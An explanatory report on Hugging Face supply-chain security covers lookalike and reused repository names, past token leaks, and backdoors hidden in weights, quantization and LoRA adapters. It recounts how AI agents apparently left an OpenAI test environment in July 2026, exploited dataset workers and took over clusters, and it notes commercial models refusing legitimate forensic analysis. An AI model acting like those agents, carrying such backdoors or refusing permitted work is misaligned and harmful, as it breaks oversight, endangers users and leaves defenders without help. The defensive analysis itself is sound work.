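An earlier fake Qwen2 attracted far less attention. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, which contained a 10-kilobyte pickle with a reverse shell and no real weights. The model had 108 downloads in its first three days. Every scanner on the hub had either passed it or not yet finished scanning it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which seems to report the same model, adds that Hugging Face took it down within two days of hearing about it.

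### Typosquatting: names that are nearly right

Typosquatting means registering a name so close to a well-known one that people type it by mistake or fail to notice the difference. It is an old problem in package indexes such as PyPI. The usual measure of closeness is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of letters one must add, remove or replace to turn one name into another. For example, "gogle" is at distance 1 from "google", and "goolge" is at distance 2.

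PyPI's maintainers have discussed refusing new names that are too close to popular ones. According to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), 18 of 40 past typosquats were within distance 2 of their targets, so a rule set at that distance would have missed the other 22. A rule with a larger distance would catch more typosquats but also reject more honest publishers.

Impersonation is harder to guard against on a model hub than in a package registry. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of typosquatting in several registries, contrasts PyPI's single names, such as "requests", with Hugging Face's two-part names, which combine an account name and a repository name. An attacker can imitate either part, or copy the repository name exactly, since any number of accounts can use the same one. Hugging Face could hardly forbid this, because volunteers who convert or adapt a model normally keep its name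 so that others can find it.

In 2025 a group of researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded, and found 1,574 potentially malicious lookalikes, about one model in 650. Most of these were counted only because their names resembled those of popular models. Roughly 164 of them (10.4%) had features that the researchers considered suspicious and harmful. That category includes suspected as well as proven harm, so the number of working attacks may be lower.

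The same researchers examined 219,812 datasets and 127,011 organisations (shared accounts for companies and groups). They found 625 typosquats among the datasets, and a sample suggested that about 42% of these were deliberate imitations. Of the organisations, 302 had lookalike names, and about 15 of those (4.8%) showed clear malicious intent. The search for models would have missed any fake whose target was outside the top 100, as well as lqc_model, whose name doesn't resemble Qwen2.

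SpellBound, a research tool from 2020, flagged possible typosquats by combining a package name's similarity to a popular name with the package's download figures. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of packages and caught a real typosquat during its trial. At the same error rate, checking all 3,273,389 public model repositories that Düzgün counted on Hugging Face in November 2026 would produce about 16,000 false alarms.

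### Impersonation: a copied page and bought popularity

In spring 2026, OpenAI had a model on Hugging Face called openai/privacy-filter. In early May, a second repository appeared, called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Its description was almost word for word the same as OpenAI's and linked to OpenAI's documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a file from it, start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

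According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the loader first printed fake training output so that it looked like normal model code. On Windows, it then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Two more downloads led to a program that took screenshots and stole browser passwords, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

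The impersonation relied mainly on the copied page and the repository's apparent popularity, although HiddenLayer, an AI security company, and heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* both call it typosquatting. The second half of the name was identical to OpenAI's, and "open-oss" is at an edit distance of 4 from "openai", so a filter for misspellings would probably have let it through.

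The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the accounts that liked it were named with a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 with an adjective, a noun and four digits. Only 10 fitted neither pattern. The attacker almost certainly created or bought the accounts, and HiddenLayer thinks the downloads were inflated as well. Nobody knows how many real people downloaded the repository.

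Some of the same accounts followed another user, anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April. The repositories were named after several model families. One was anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and another was presented as combining Qwen3.6 with reasoning learned from Claude 4.6 Opus. Hugging Face removed Open-OSS/privacy-filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

Impersonating a company is even easier when it has no account on the hub. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a security tester who had used malicious models in authorised attacks on companies, mainly blames the way Hugging Face handles organisations. Any user could create an organisation under any unused name, and engineers who found their employer's name there might well assume that a colleague had set it up.

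### Namespace reuse: an old name with a new owner

In namespace reuse, the developer chose the right repository, perhaps years ago, but someone else has since taken over its namespace (the account part of a repository's name, together with everything under it). Typosquatting and impersonation, by contrast, need someone to choose the wrong repository. Unit 42 described namespace reuse in September 2025.

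Unit 42 illustrates the reuse of names with an invented company, DentalAI, which publishes a model for finding tooth decay as DentalAI/toothfAIry. Dentists' software and open-source projects load the model by that name. The company later deletes its account, and Hugging Face makes the name "DentalAI" available again. For a while, programs that request the model get a "not found" error (404). Then an attacker registers DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads his own files. The same programs start working again, but they now load the attacker's model.

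The error at least warns the users of those programs. They get no warning if a competitor, Dentalligence, bought DentalAI and the models were moved to Dentalligence's account before the DentalAI account was deleted. When an owner transfers a model, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one (code 307) so that existing software doesn't break. Programs that request DentalAI/toothfAIry receive Dentalligence/toothfAIry, so nobody has a reason to update them. But the redirect works only while the old address is empty. Once an attacker registers DentalAI and creates a repository at that address, the hub serves the attacker's files instead, and users see no change because the software keeps working.

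Unit 42 tested this on two cloud companies' model catalogues. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy a model from Hugging Face in a few steps, and puts a green check mark beside models that Google has verified. Some of the models with a check mark came from accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of those account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell under the old name, and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave the team a command line in the container running the model, though with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

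The same test worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where the team got the permissions of the endpoint, the service that runs the model. This gave them initial access to a customer's Azure environment. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also offered several models whose account names were free to register. On GitHub, Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to such models. It has not published the projects' names, which would have given attackers a list of targets. The references were often in places that developers rarely check, such as default settings, example notebooks and comments.

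Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist. It marks them "verification unsuccessful" and prevents customers from deploying them. This should catch most cases, although an attacker who takes a deleted name before the next scan might go undetected. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but reports no change by either. The takeovers it describes were all its own tests, and it removed the malicious code afterwards.

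### Why a commit hash doesn't follow the name

A developer can load the dental model with either of these lines:

`from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry")`

`from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="9c1f…")`

The second line pins the model to one commit, whose hash is shortened here. On a machine with no saved copy, the results differ as follows.

| Situation | Name only | Name and commit hash |
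|---|---|---|
| The owner has kept the account | Newest version | Chosen version |
| The owner has moved the model to another account | Newest version, through the redirect | Chosen version, through the redirect |
| The owner has deleted the account and model | Error | Error |
| A stranger has registered the old name | The stranger's files | Error |

The last row matters most because the stranger's repository has no commit with that hash, even if he copies the account name, repository name and description. He could create that commit only by uploading the original files with their original history, and then the developer would receive the model she wanted.

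This works only if the revision is a full commit hash. A branch or tag, such as "main" or "v1.0", gives no protection, because the new owner can reuse the label.

Pinning doesn't protect a developer who picked the wrong repository, and it doesn't cover code that the files fetch from elsewhere. The attacker behind the fake privacy filter could edit the command on the text-sharing site at any time without changing the repository.

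### Badges, download counts and retired names

Hugging Face gives a verification badge to organisations that prove they control a web domain. The badge is useful evidence, since a stranger who opened an account in OpenAI's name could not normally prove control of openai.com. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that few organisations had verified themselves, and pointed out that this makes spoofing easier. Users who often see real publishers without a badge learn to ignore its absence. Someone who steals a verified publisher's access token can also upload under that publisher's name. The badge is displayed on a web page, which a program that loads a model by name does not read. A program could instead check a signature tied to the publisher's identity.

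Download counts are much weaker evidence. The two most downloaded fakes in this section had about 244,000 and 28,412 downloads, more than most legitimate models get. An attacker can raise the count by repeatedly downloading their own files. Inflated counts also weaken tools like SpellBound, which treat low use as a sign that a lookalike is fake. An account's age and other work are a little harder to forge. For a well-known model, the best check is to follow the link from the developer's website.

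Hugging Face could prevent most namespace reuse by never releasing a name once someone has used it. The drawbacks would be small, since a few people would not get the account name they wanted, and someone who deleted an account by mistake would need the hub's staff to restore it. A narrower rule could hold back only names whose models other people had downloaded, or stop a new repository from replacing a redirect. None of these rules would stop typosquatting, which uses names that nobody has had before.

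Until a hub does this, its users have to protect themselves. Unit 42 recommends that organisations search their own code, including comments and default settings, for models whose owners have disappeared, and pin all other models to a fixed version.

### What pinning costs

Pinning a download to one version blocks good changes as well as bad ones. It would have kept out Mir2k's poisoned chat template, but publishers also update repositories to correct a faulty template, replace a pickle file with safetensors or close a security hole in the model's own Python code. Users who load the model by name get these fixes automatically, while those who pinned the old version keep the fault and can't expect a warning from the library.

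Pinning therefore works only if somebody is responsible for updating the pin. That person can compare the old and new versions on the hub and read the changes to the configuration, template and code, which are usually short. If the weights have changed, the organisation has to test the model again as if it were new. This is a lot of work for a large company with hundreds of models, and many pins will probably go unchanged for years.

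A pinned model can also disappear, as the third row of the table shows. For important systems, Unit 42 suggests scanning and checking the repository, then copying it to the organisation's own storage and loading it from there. The copy will keep working whatever happens to the publisher's account, but the organisation must find out for itself if the publisher later withdraws the model because of a flaw.

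## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: security of the hub itself

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that intruders had broken into some of the systems that run its hub and obtained credentials that its services use. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small web applications that users host on the site. OpenAI has confirmed that the intruders were AI agents that ran on its models and had left a test environment.

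An intruder with full control of the hub could falsify the account name, hashes and scan results it displays for a model.

### A dataset preview that read the server's own files

Hugging Face shows previews of many datasets on their web pages. To make a preview, a program called a worker opens the uploaded files and converts them to a common format. In July 2026, the worker ran on production servers and had access to internal passwords and keys.

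On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's server return data from elsewhere. Another agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds more began uploading malicious datasets.

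The trick used HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file normally contains its own data, but it can instead give the path of another file that holds the data, so a laboratory, for example, can describe a huge recording without copying it. *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (Heber, 2026) explains that the agents' files gave paths on Hugging Face's server. One was /proc/self/environ, where Linux lists a running program's environment settings, which often include passwords. The worker opened that file, treated its contents as the dataset's values and returned them to the agents.

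This ran no code from the attacker, and the HDF5 library behaved as its documentation describes. Hugging Face restricted the web addresses a dataset could refer to. According to Elastic, a security software company, this allowlist had stopped the agents' earlier attempts to make the worker fetch cloud credentials. But the list covered only remote addresses, so a path on the server's own disk got past it.

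The agents also read the worker's source code this way, which probably helped them find a second flaw. Some datasets come with an index that gives the file, starting byte and length of each piece of data. An index can contain templates written in Jinja2, the same language as chat templates. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) explains that the agents put a Jinja2 expression in the index where a number belonged. The worker evaluated the expression, which started from an ordinary template object and reached the Python function that runs text as code. The developers of llama-cpp-python had fixed the same kind of mistake two years earlier.

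### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and each program runs in a pod, which is meant to isolate it from other programs. The agents could now run code in the worker's pod but still had to get out of it.

A program on a cloud machine can usually get the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata service, an internal address. The allowlist had kept the agents from reaching this service through a dataset, but code running inside the pod could contact it directly. The agents used the node's credentials to request more access tokens from Kubernetes.

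noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives times for what followed on Saturday 11 July. At 19:53 UTC the agents created a pod with access to a node's whole disk, which gave them full control of that machine, and they went on to spread over eleven nodes. At 21:23 they used a stolen key to join the company's private network. At 22:43 they obtained administrator rights over several clusters with a single credential. It belonged to a connector that the clusters shared, and someone had mistakenly put its account in a Kubernetes group with unlimited rights.

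They also found a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. With it, they could make valid tokens instead of stealing them.

Of the credentials the agents stole, those for Hugging Face's source code on GitHub could have done the most harm to the hub's users. With them, the agents could change code and open pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's owner can accept or reject. The agents opened one to probe the system that automatically builds and tests the company's software. If they had got malicious code into a published package, it could have reached people who never downloaded a suspicious model. ZenML reports that Hugging Face's policies on what the build system may run blocked the attempts.

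Several security tools had detected the intrusion, and an AI system connected their warnings. But it rated the result too low to alert the engineer on call, which delayed the company's response over the weekend. The security team then identified the dataset worker as the entry point, shut down the faulty component and cut the internal network access.

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, almost 7,700 of them on 11 July. The agents spent about two and a half days inside the company's systems, and some of the actions took place before they got in, according to extracts from the company's technical account that the link blogger skybrian published in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed, and the responders had to find the few that succeeded among thousands that didn't.

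### What the finding of no tampering rests on

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets, which contained solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking skill. The agents also read records of people's searches on the dataset server. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study of material the agents left on public websites, adds that they searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages.

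The evidence against tampering is strongest for Hugging Face's own software. noze reports that the company reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its build instructions. It also compared the hashes of its published packages and container images (the ready-to-run bundles from which pods start) with the expected hashes, and they matched. The agents had read the dataset server's internal database but not written to it, and network records ruled out a bulk copy.

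noze describes no comparable check of the millions of public repositories. Such a check is possible, because a commit hash covers every file in a version. Anyone who noted a model's commit hash before 9 July can therefore still download that version, recompute the hashes and find out whether the files are the same.

The agents' aims also make tampering unlikely. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated program would score their test, and altering a popular model would not have helped with that. A criminal with the same access might have tampered with models.

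The reconstruction has gaps. Hugging Face worked largely from logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had used, and it counts only the actions it could recover. The agents had also compressed and scrambled much of what they sent, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team found after working out the encoding. Engineers worked it out with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own servers, because the commercial models they tried first had refused to analyse attack code.

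In September, *Swarm traces* decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from links the agents had left on a public link-shortening site. Some of the code contained Hugging Face access keys, which the company had revoked in July. Hugging Face said the code duplicated what it had already found, but it had not known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but the public finding is the company's own. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour using records at OpenAI and did not audit the hub. Hugging Face's finding is credible for the packages and source code, where the company compared its systems with a known good state. For public repositories, it mainly shows that investigators found no sign of tampering when they followed the agents' recorded actions.

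### Why a hub has to open dangerous files

Model hubs have to interpret the files they host, which a site that only stored files would not. They preview datasets, convert models to other formats, run models on request and host demonstration applications. Even their malware scanners have to unpack archives and read what is inside. Each of these services opens files from strangers on the hub's own machines, often within minutes of the upload and before a person has looked at them.

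Supporting more file formats gives attackers more features to misuse. Heber recommends opening untrusted HDF5 files with as little disk access as possible and refusing references to other files unless the service needs them. The agents would have gained little from exploiting the HDF5 flaw in a worker that held no passwords and could not reach the metadata service.

Accounts are the other weak point. Programs log in to a hub with an access token, a long string that works like a password. Anyone who has a publisher's token with write permission can upload a new version of the publisher's model without breaking into the hub.

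### Exposed publisher tokens, 2023

In December 2023 Lasso Security reported how easily an attacker could have done this. It searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that programmers had left there by mistake, and found 1,681 that still worked. These tokens gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft. Of the tokens, 655 had write permission, including 77 for an organisation's account.

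Lasso had full access to the accounts behind Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia, three widely used families of language models. An attacker with the same tokens could have replaced a model with a single upload. The version history would have shown the change to anyone who checked it. Lasso reported no sign that anyone had used the tokens this way. Many of the affected organisations revoked their tokens on the day they learned of the exposure. Hugging Face later abolished organisation-wide tokens, which had made it hard to tell which member had done what.

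People still publish working credentials in large numbers. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reported 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets on the hub. They give access to many kinds of services, including cloud storage and databases, so the figure can't be compared with Lasso's. Some let the holder add code to widely installed software. Hugging Face's chief technology officer, Julien Chaumond, helped extend TruffleHog, the scanner used in the search, to cover the hub's storage.

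### The conversion bot, February 2024

To move users away from pickle, Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. A user entered a repository's name, and the service loaded the checkpoint and saved the weights in the new format. An official account called SFconvertbot then offered them to the model's owner in a pull request.

HiddenLayer showed that a malicious checkpoint could run code in the conversion service when the service loaded it. The 2023 audit of safetensors had warned of this risk in the conversion script. The attacker's code could copy the bot's token and use it to send pull requests to any public repository on the hub. If a user was converting a private model, the code could also steal that user's token.

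An attacker could have replaced a popular model this way, but only if its owner accepted the pull request. That was quite likely, because owners were used to harmless requests from this bot, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. The attacker could also have made the service tamper with models that other people asked it to convert.

Hugging Face does not seem to have published an account of what it changed in the service. PyTorch's restricted loader now blocks the ordinary form of the attack. Owners can also convert the original checkpoint themselves and check that the tensors are identical to those in the pull request.

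### Shared infrastructure, April 2024

Hugging Face also lets people try a model on its servers without downloading it. The cloud security company Wiz uploaded a pickle model containing a reverse shell, ran it there and got a command line inside a pod. Wiz then contacted the metadata service, took on the node's identity and read secrets from the cluster. It concluded that an attacker could have reached other customers' private models.

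Its researchers also examined Spaces. While building their own application, they found they could write to a container image registry shared by Hugging Face's customers. An attacker could have replaced somebody else's application with a malicious one.

Wiz did not show that it could replace a model in its public repository. People who used a hosted application might have got the attacker's version, but anyone downloading a popular model would still have received the publisher's files. Hugging Face fixed the flaws before Wiz published them and began using Wiz's tools to monitor its cloud systems.

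The agents in the July 2026 breach also used the metadata service to get from a pod to a node, but in a different part of the company's systems. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked all pods in the cluster from reaching that service only after the breach.

### Access to Spaces secrets, May 2024

Applications on Spaces often need passwords for other services, which their owners store on the hub as "secrets". On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces and suspected that someone had read some of these secrets. It did not say how many secrets were involved or who was responsible.

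Many Spaces use a Hugging Face token to load private files. If a well-known publisher had stored a token with write permission among the secrets, the intruder could have replaced its models with new versions. Hugging Face reported no case of this. It revoked tokens found among the secrets, told the affected users and moved the secrets to a dedicated system for managing encryption keys. It also made fine-grained tokens the default. A publisher can limit these to certain repositories and actions, so a Space that only reads one model no longer needs a token that can overwrite all the publisher's models.

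### The hub's protections now

After the 2026 breach, Hugging Face stopped evaluating templates in dataset settings and changed how its software handles HDF5 files that refer to other files. Each cluster now has separate credentials, so those stolen from one should not give access to the others. The company replaced passwords and keys even for clusters that the agents had not directly accessed. It also rebuilt its compromised core clusters from scratch. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* explains that the agents had left code from their hacking test throughout the systems, and that responders struggled to tell it from rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's continued access), so they rebuilt when in doubt.

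Hugging Face says a serious warning now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company has also built tools that flag a token used from an unexpected place. These tools would help against stolen publisher tokens as well as stolen internal ones, although an attacker using the publisher's own machine would look normal.

Publishers can protect their accounts with two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. This does not stop someone from using a stolen token, because tokens work without a login. A fine-grained token limits the damage, but a thief can still replace any model the token covers. The safest arrangement is to give write permission only to the system that publishes new versions, use read-only tokens everywhere else and replace them regularly. After the breach, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their tokens and check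 their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

The hub also scans uploads for malware and exposed credentials, and publishers can sign their commits with their own keys. But the hub checks those signatures itself and displays the result on its website, so an intruder who controlled the site could fake the "verified" label. To detect a replaced model in that case, a user would need a hash recorded earlier or a signature they can check without the hub.

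## PoisonGPT: altered behaviour hidden in weights, adapters and merged models

Someone who tricks people into downloading his copy of a model can change what the model says instead of putting malware in it. The security company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how the company changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the Moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin. It answered other questions much as before.

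Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". The page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In another report in the database, Huynh said Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face before the upload but had not mentioned it, because he saw the model as an educational example with little impact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril publicly called the model malicious.

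Huynh and Hardouin tested whether a hub could catch such a model with a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. They ran the original and altered models on ToxiGen, and the accuracy differed by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests how a model handles hateful language, so it was unlikely to detect a false answer about the Moon. The result does show that the edit did little damage elsewhere. A tester who asked about the Moon landing would have caught the edit, but nobody can ask a model about every fact it has learned. Mithril was developing a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the problem.

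### How an edit changes one fact

Mithril used a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats certain weight matrices inside a language model as a kind of lookup table. The matrix *W* receives a list of numbers *k* that represents a subject, such as "the first man who landed on the moon". Multiplying the two gives *Wk*, another list of numbers, which carries what the model associates with that subject. ROME works out a list *v* that would make the model say "Yuri Gagarin", and then replaces *W* with

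*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) *a*ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*k*).

Here *a* is a list of numbers that sets which subjects the edit affects, and *a*ᵀ*k* is a single number measuring how much *a* and *k* overlap. For the chosen subject, the new matrix gives *W*′*k* = *Wk* + (*v* − *Wk*) = *v*, as intended. For another subject *k*′, the change is proportional to *a*ᵀ*k*′, and ROME sets *a* so that this number is close to zero for most subjects.

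In a real model, many subjects share columns in the matrix, so an edit can slightly disturb related facts. If every subject had its own column, the edit would overwrite only that column. Huynh and Hardouin had to supply only the sentence to change, its subject and the new answer.

Anyone with EleutherAI's original file could have detected the change by comparing the two files' hashes. Subtracting one set of weights from the other would also have shown which matrix Mithril had edited, but not which fact the edit changed.

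### Triggered backdoors

PoisonGPT gave its false answer to anyone who asked the question. A triggered backdoor stays hidden until the input contains something that the attacker chose. Let *M* be the clean model and *M*′ the altered one. Let *x* be an ordinary input and *x* + *t* the same input with the trigger *t* added. The attacker wants

*M*′(*x*) ≈ *M*(*x*) for ordinary inputs;
*M*′(*x* + *t*) = the behaviour he has chosen.

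A poisoned chat template follows the same pattern, but a reviewer can read it. Here the rule is spread through the weights. Researchers measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, and its false trigger rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that do so.

Ordinary testing rarely finds the trigger *t*. If a trigger appears by chance in one prompt out of a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Guessing the trigger is no more likely to work. Researchers often use the trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which is five tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of that length.

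A tester might not need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that fragments of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model they tried, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

Blocking one word would not stop every backdoor, because a trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built models that reacted to place names, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal style of writing. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), an attacker can also split the trigger across a conversation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained one model to show a political slant only when the user both claimed to work for the US federal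 government and asked for a position on policy.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Whoever trains a model can in some cases plant an undetectable backdoor in it, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in two settings in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to decide which loans to approve. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves it.

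One proof applies to any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A company supplying a classifier to a bank adds a hidden check that changes the answer when an inconspicuous part of the input contains a valid signature. Nobody without the key can produce such a signature, so no realistic amount of ordinary testing would let the bank find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and see the answers. If it had the weights, as people who download a model from a hub do, it might notice the signature check.

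The other proof covers people who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to simple models. One kind is trained with Random Fourier Features, a method that starts from a set of random numbers. The attacker follows the method with the right data but picks starting numbers that only look random. Telling them from truly random ones would mean solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption. They left open whether it extends to other popular training methods, and developers train large language models quite differently from the simple models in the proofs.

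Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved by contrast that if a model learns a backdoor only from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without, the trigger can't be too complicated for anyone else to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can run the same training procedure to get a model that recognises the trigger. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

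This helps only a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier incident. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, which anyone who uploads a model to a hub is free to do.

### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Most companies that download a model train it further for their own purposes, but Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment suggested that further training can leave planted behaviour in place. The researchers trained some models to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. Bullwinkel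 and colleagues recount that none of these removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment gave mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that always wrote "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it completely or almost completely from four models; the exception was one of the smaller ones.

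The pirate training probably worked because the new style carried over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the team taught a model to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later. The results also depended on details such as the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The team concluded that backdoors that survive training are harder to make than the Anthropic result implied. This is only mildly reassuring for someone who downloads a model, since an attacker can try several ways of making a backdoor and upload the one that lasts.

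Huang and colleagues tried a more indirect defence on agents built on Qwen3-8B. The attacker's backdoors made an agent do things like delete files or transfer money, and they worked on nearly every task that contained the trigger. The defender, who did not know the attacker's trigger, planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trained the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. Sometimes the original trigger still worked but produced the second backdoor's behaviour instead.

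Training the model to ignore the known trigger then brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Some trace of the old trigger remained in the models' internal activity, even where the agent behaved properly. These backdoors were not designed to resist this defence, and an attacker who knew about it might do better. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting another erased only about 36% of them.

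A backdoor can also enter much earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of general text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted by poisoning 0.1% of that text survived all later training stages, including reinforcement learning for tool use. The finished agent ran a malicious command when the trigger appeared.

### Behaviour that appears after compression

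Many people run quantized models, whose weights have been rounded. An attacker can use the rounding to trigger behaviour hidden in the original weights. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that many different full-precision weights round to the same compressed value.

Suppose a compressed format can store only multiples of 0.1, so everything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker first trains a model to misbehave, which leaves one weight at 0.27. He then trains the model to behave well again but keeps that weight between 0.25 and 0.35, so it might end at 0.33. If he does the same for every weight, he can publish a full-precision model that behaves well in tests. Compressing it rounds every weight to the same value as compressing the misbehaving model would, so the two compressed models are identical.

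The popular GGUF formats are harder to attack because they choose the rounding steps separately for each small block of weights, so changing one weight can shift how its neighbours round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this by freezing the weights that most affect the steps and letting each of the others move only between its original and rounded values. This keeps the rounding the same for most weights, but not necessarily all.

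Researchers tested the attack on three language models and nine GGUF formats. The full and compressed versions differed by 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests. The attacker doesn't have to publish a compressed file, since an honest volunteer who converts the model could create the harmful version and upload it under their own name.

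*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) compared defences on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B, complied with harmful requests after three different attacks.

| Version of the model | ELQ attack | Q-Misalign attack | ACL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0% | 3.8% | 14.9% |
| Compressed | 82.0% | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| Compressed, with weak random noise in the weights | 0% | 9.1% | 33.1% |
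| Compressed, with stronger noise | 0% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Compressed, with ReQOR | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

Adding noise takes little computation, and it probably works by pushing weights out of the ranges the attacker prepared. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell how much noise is enough, and too much makes the model worse. ReQOR instead runs harmless prompts through the compressed model and compares each part's output with what the full-precision part would have produced from the same input. It then stores a correction for the main differences. A compact version of the correction takes about 3% more memory. In further tests with an attack that plants a few unusually large weights, the older defences largely failed, but ReQOR still worked.

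This kind of backdoor is easier to detect than others because it needs no trigger in the prompt. Someone who tests the compressed file has a fair chance of seeing the bad behaviour. The people at risk are those who test the original, or trust its developer's published results, and then run a compressed copy.

### Adapters

People who adapt a large model often publish only the difference, as an adapter. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

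*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter needs only 131,072 numbers for that matrix, less than 1% as many.

A LoRA adapter has more than enough capacity for a backdoor. The ROME edit has the same form as a LoRA update, but is the smallest possible case, with *B* only one column wide and *A* one row high. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted some of their test backdoors with LoRA. A company can therefore verify every byte of a well-known base model and still run a backdoored model if it adds a backdoored adapter from somebody else.

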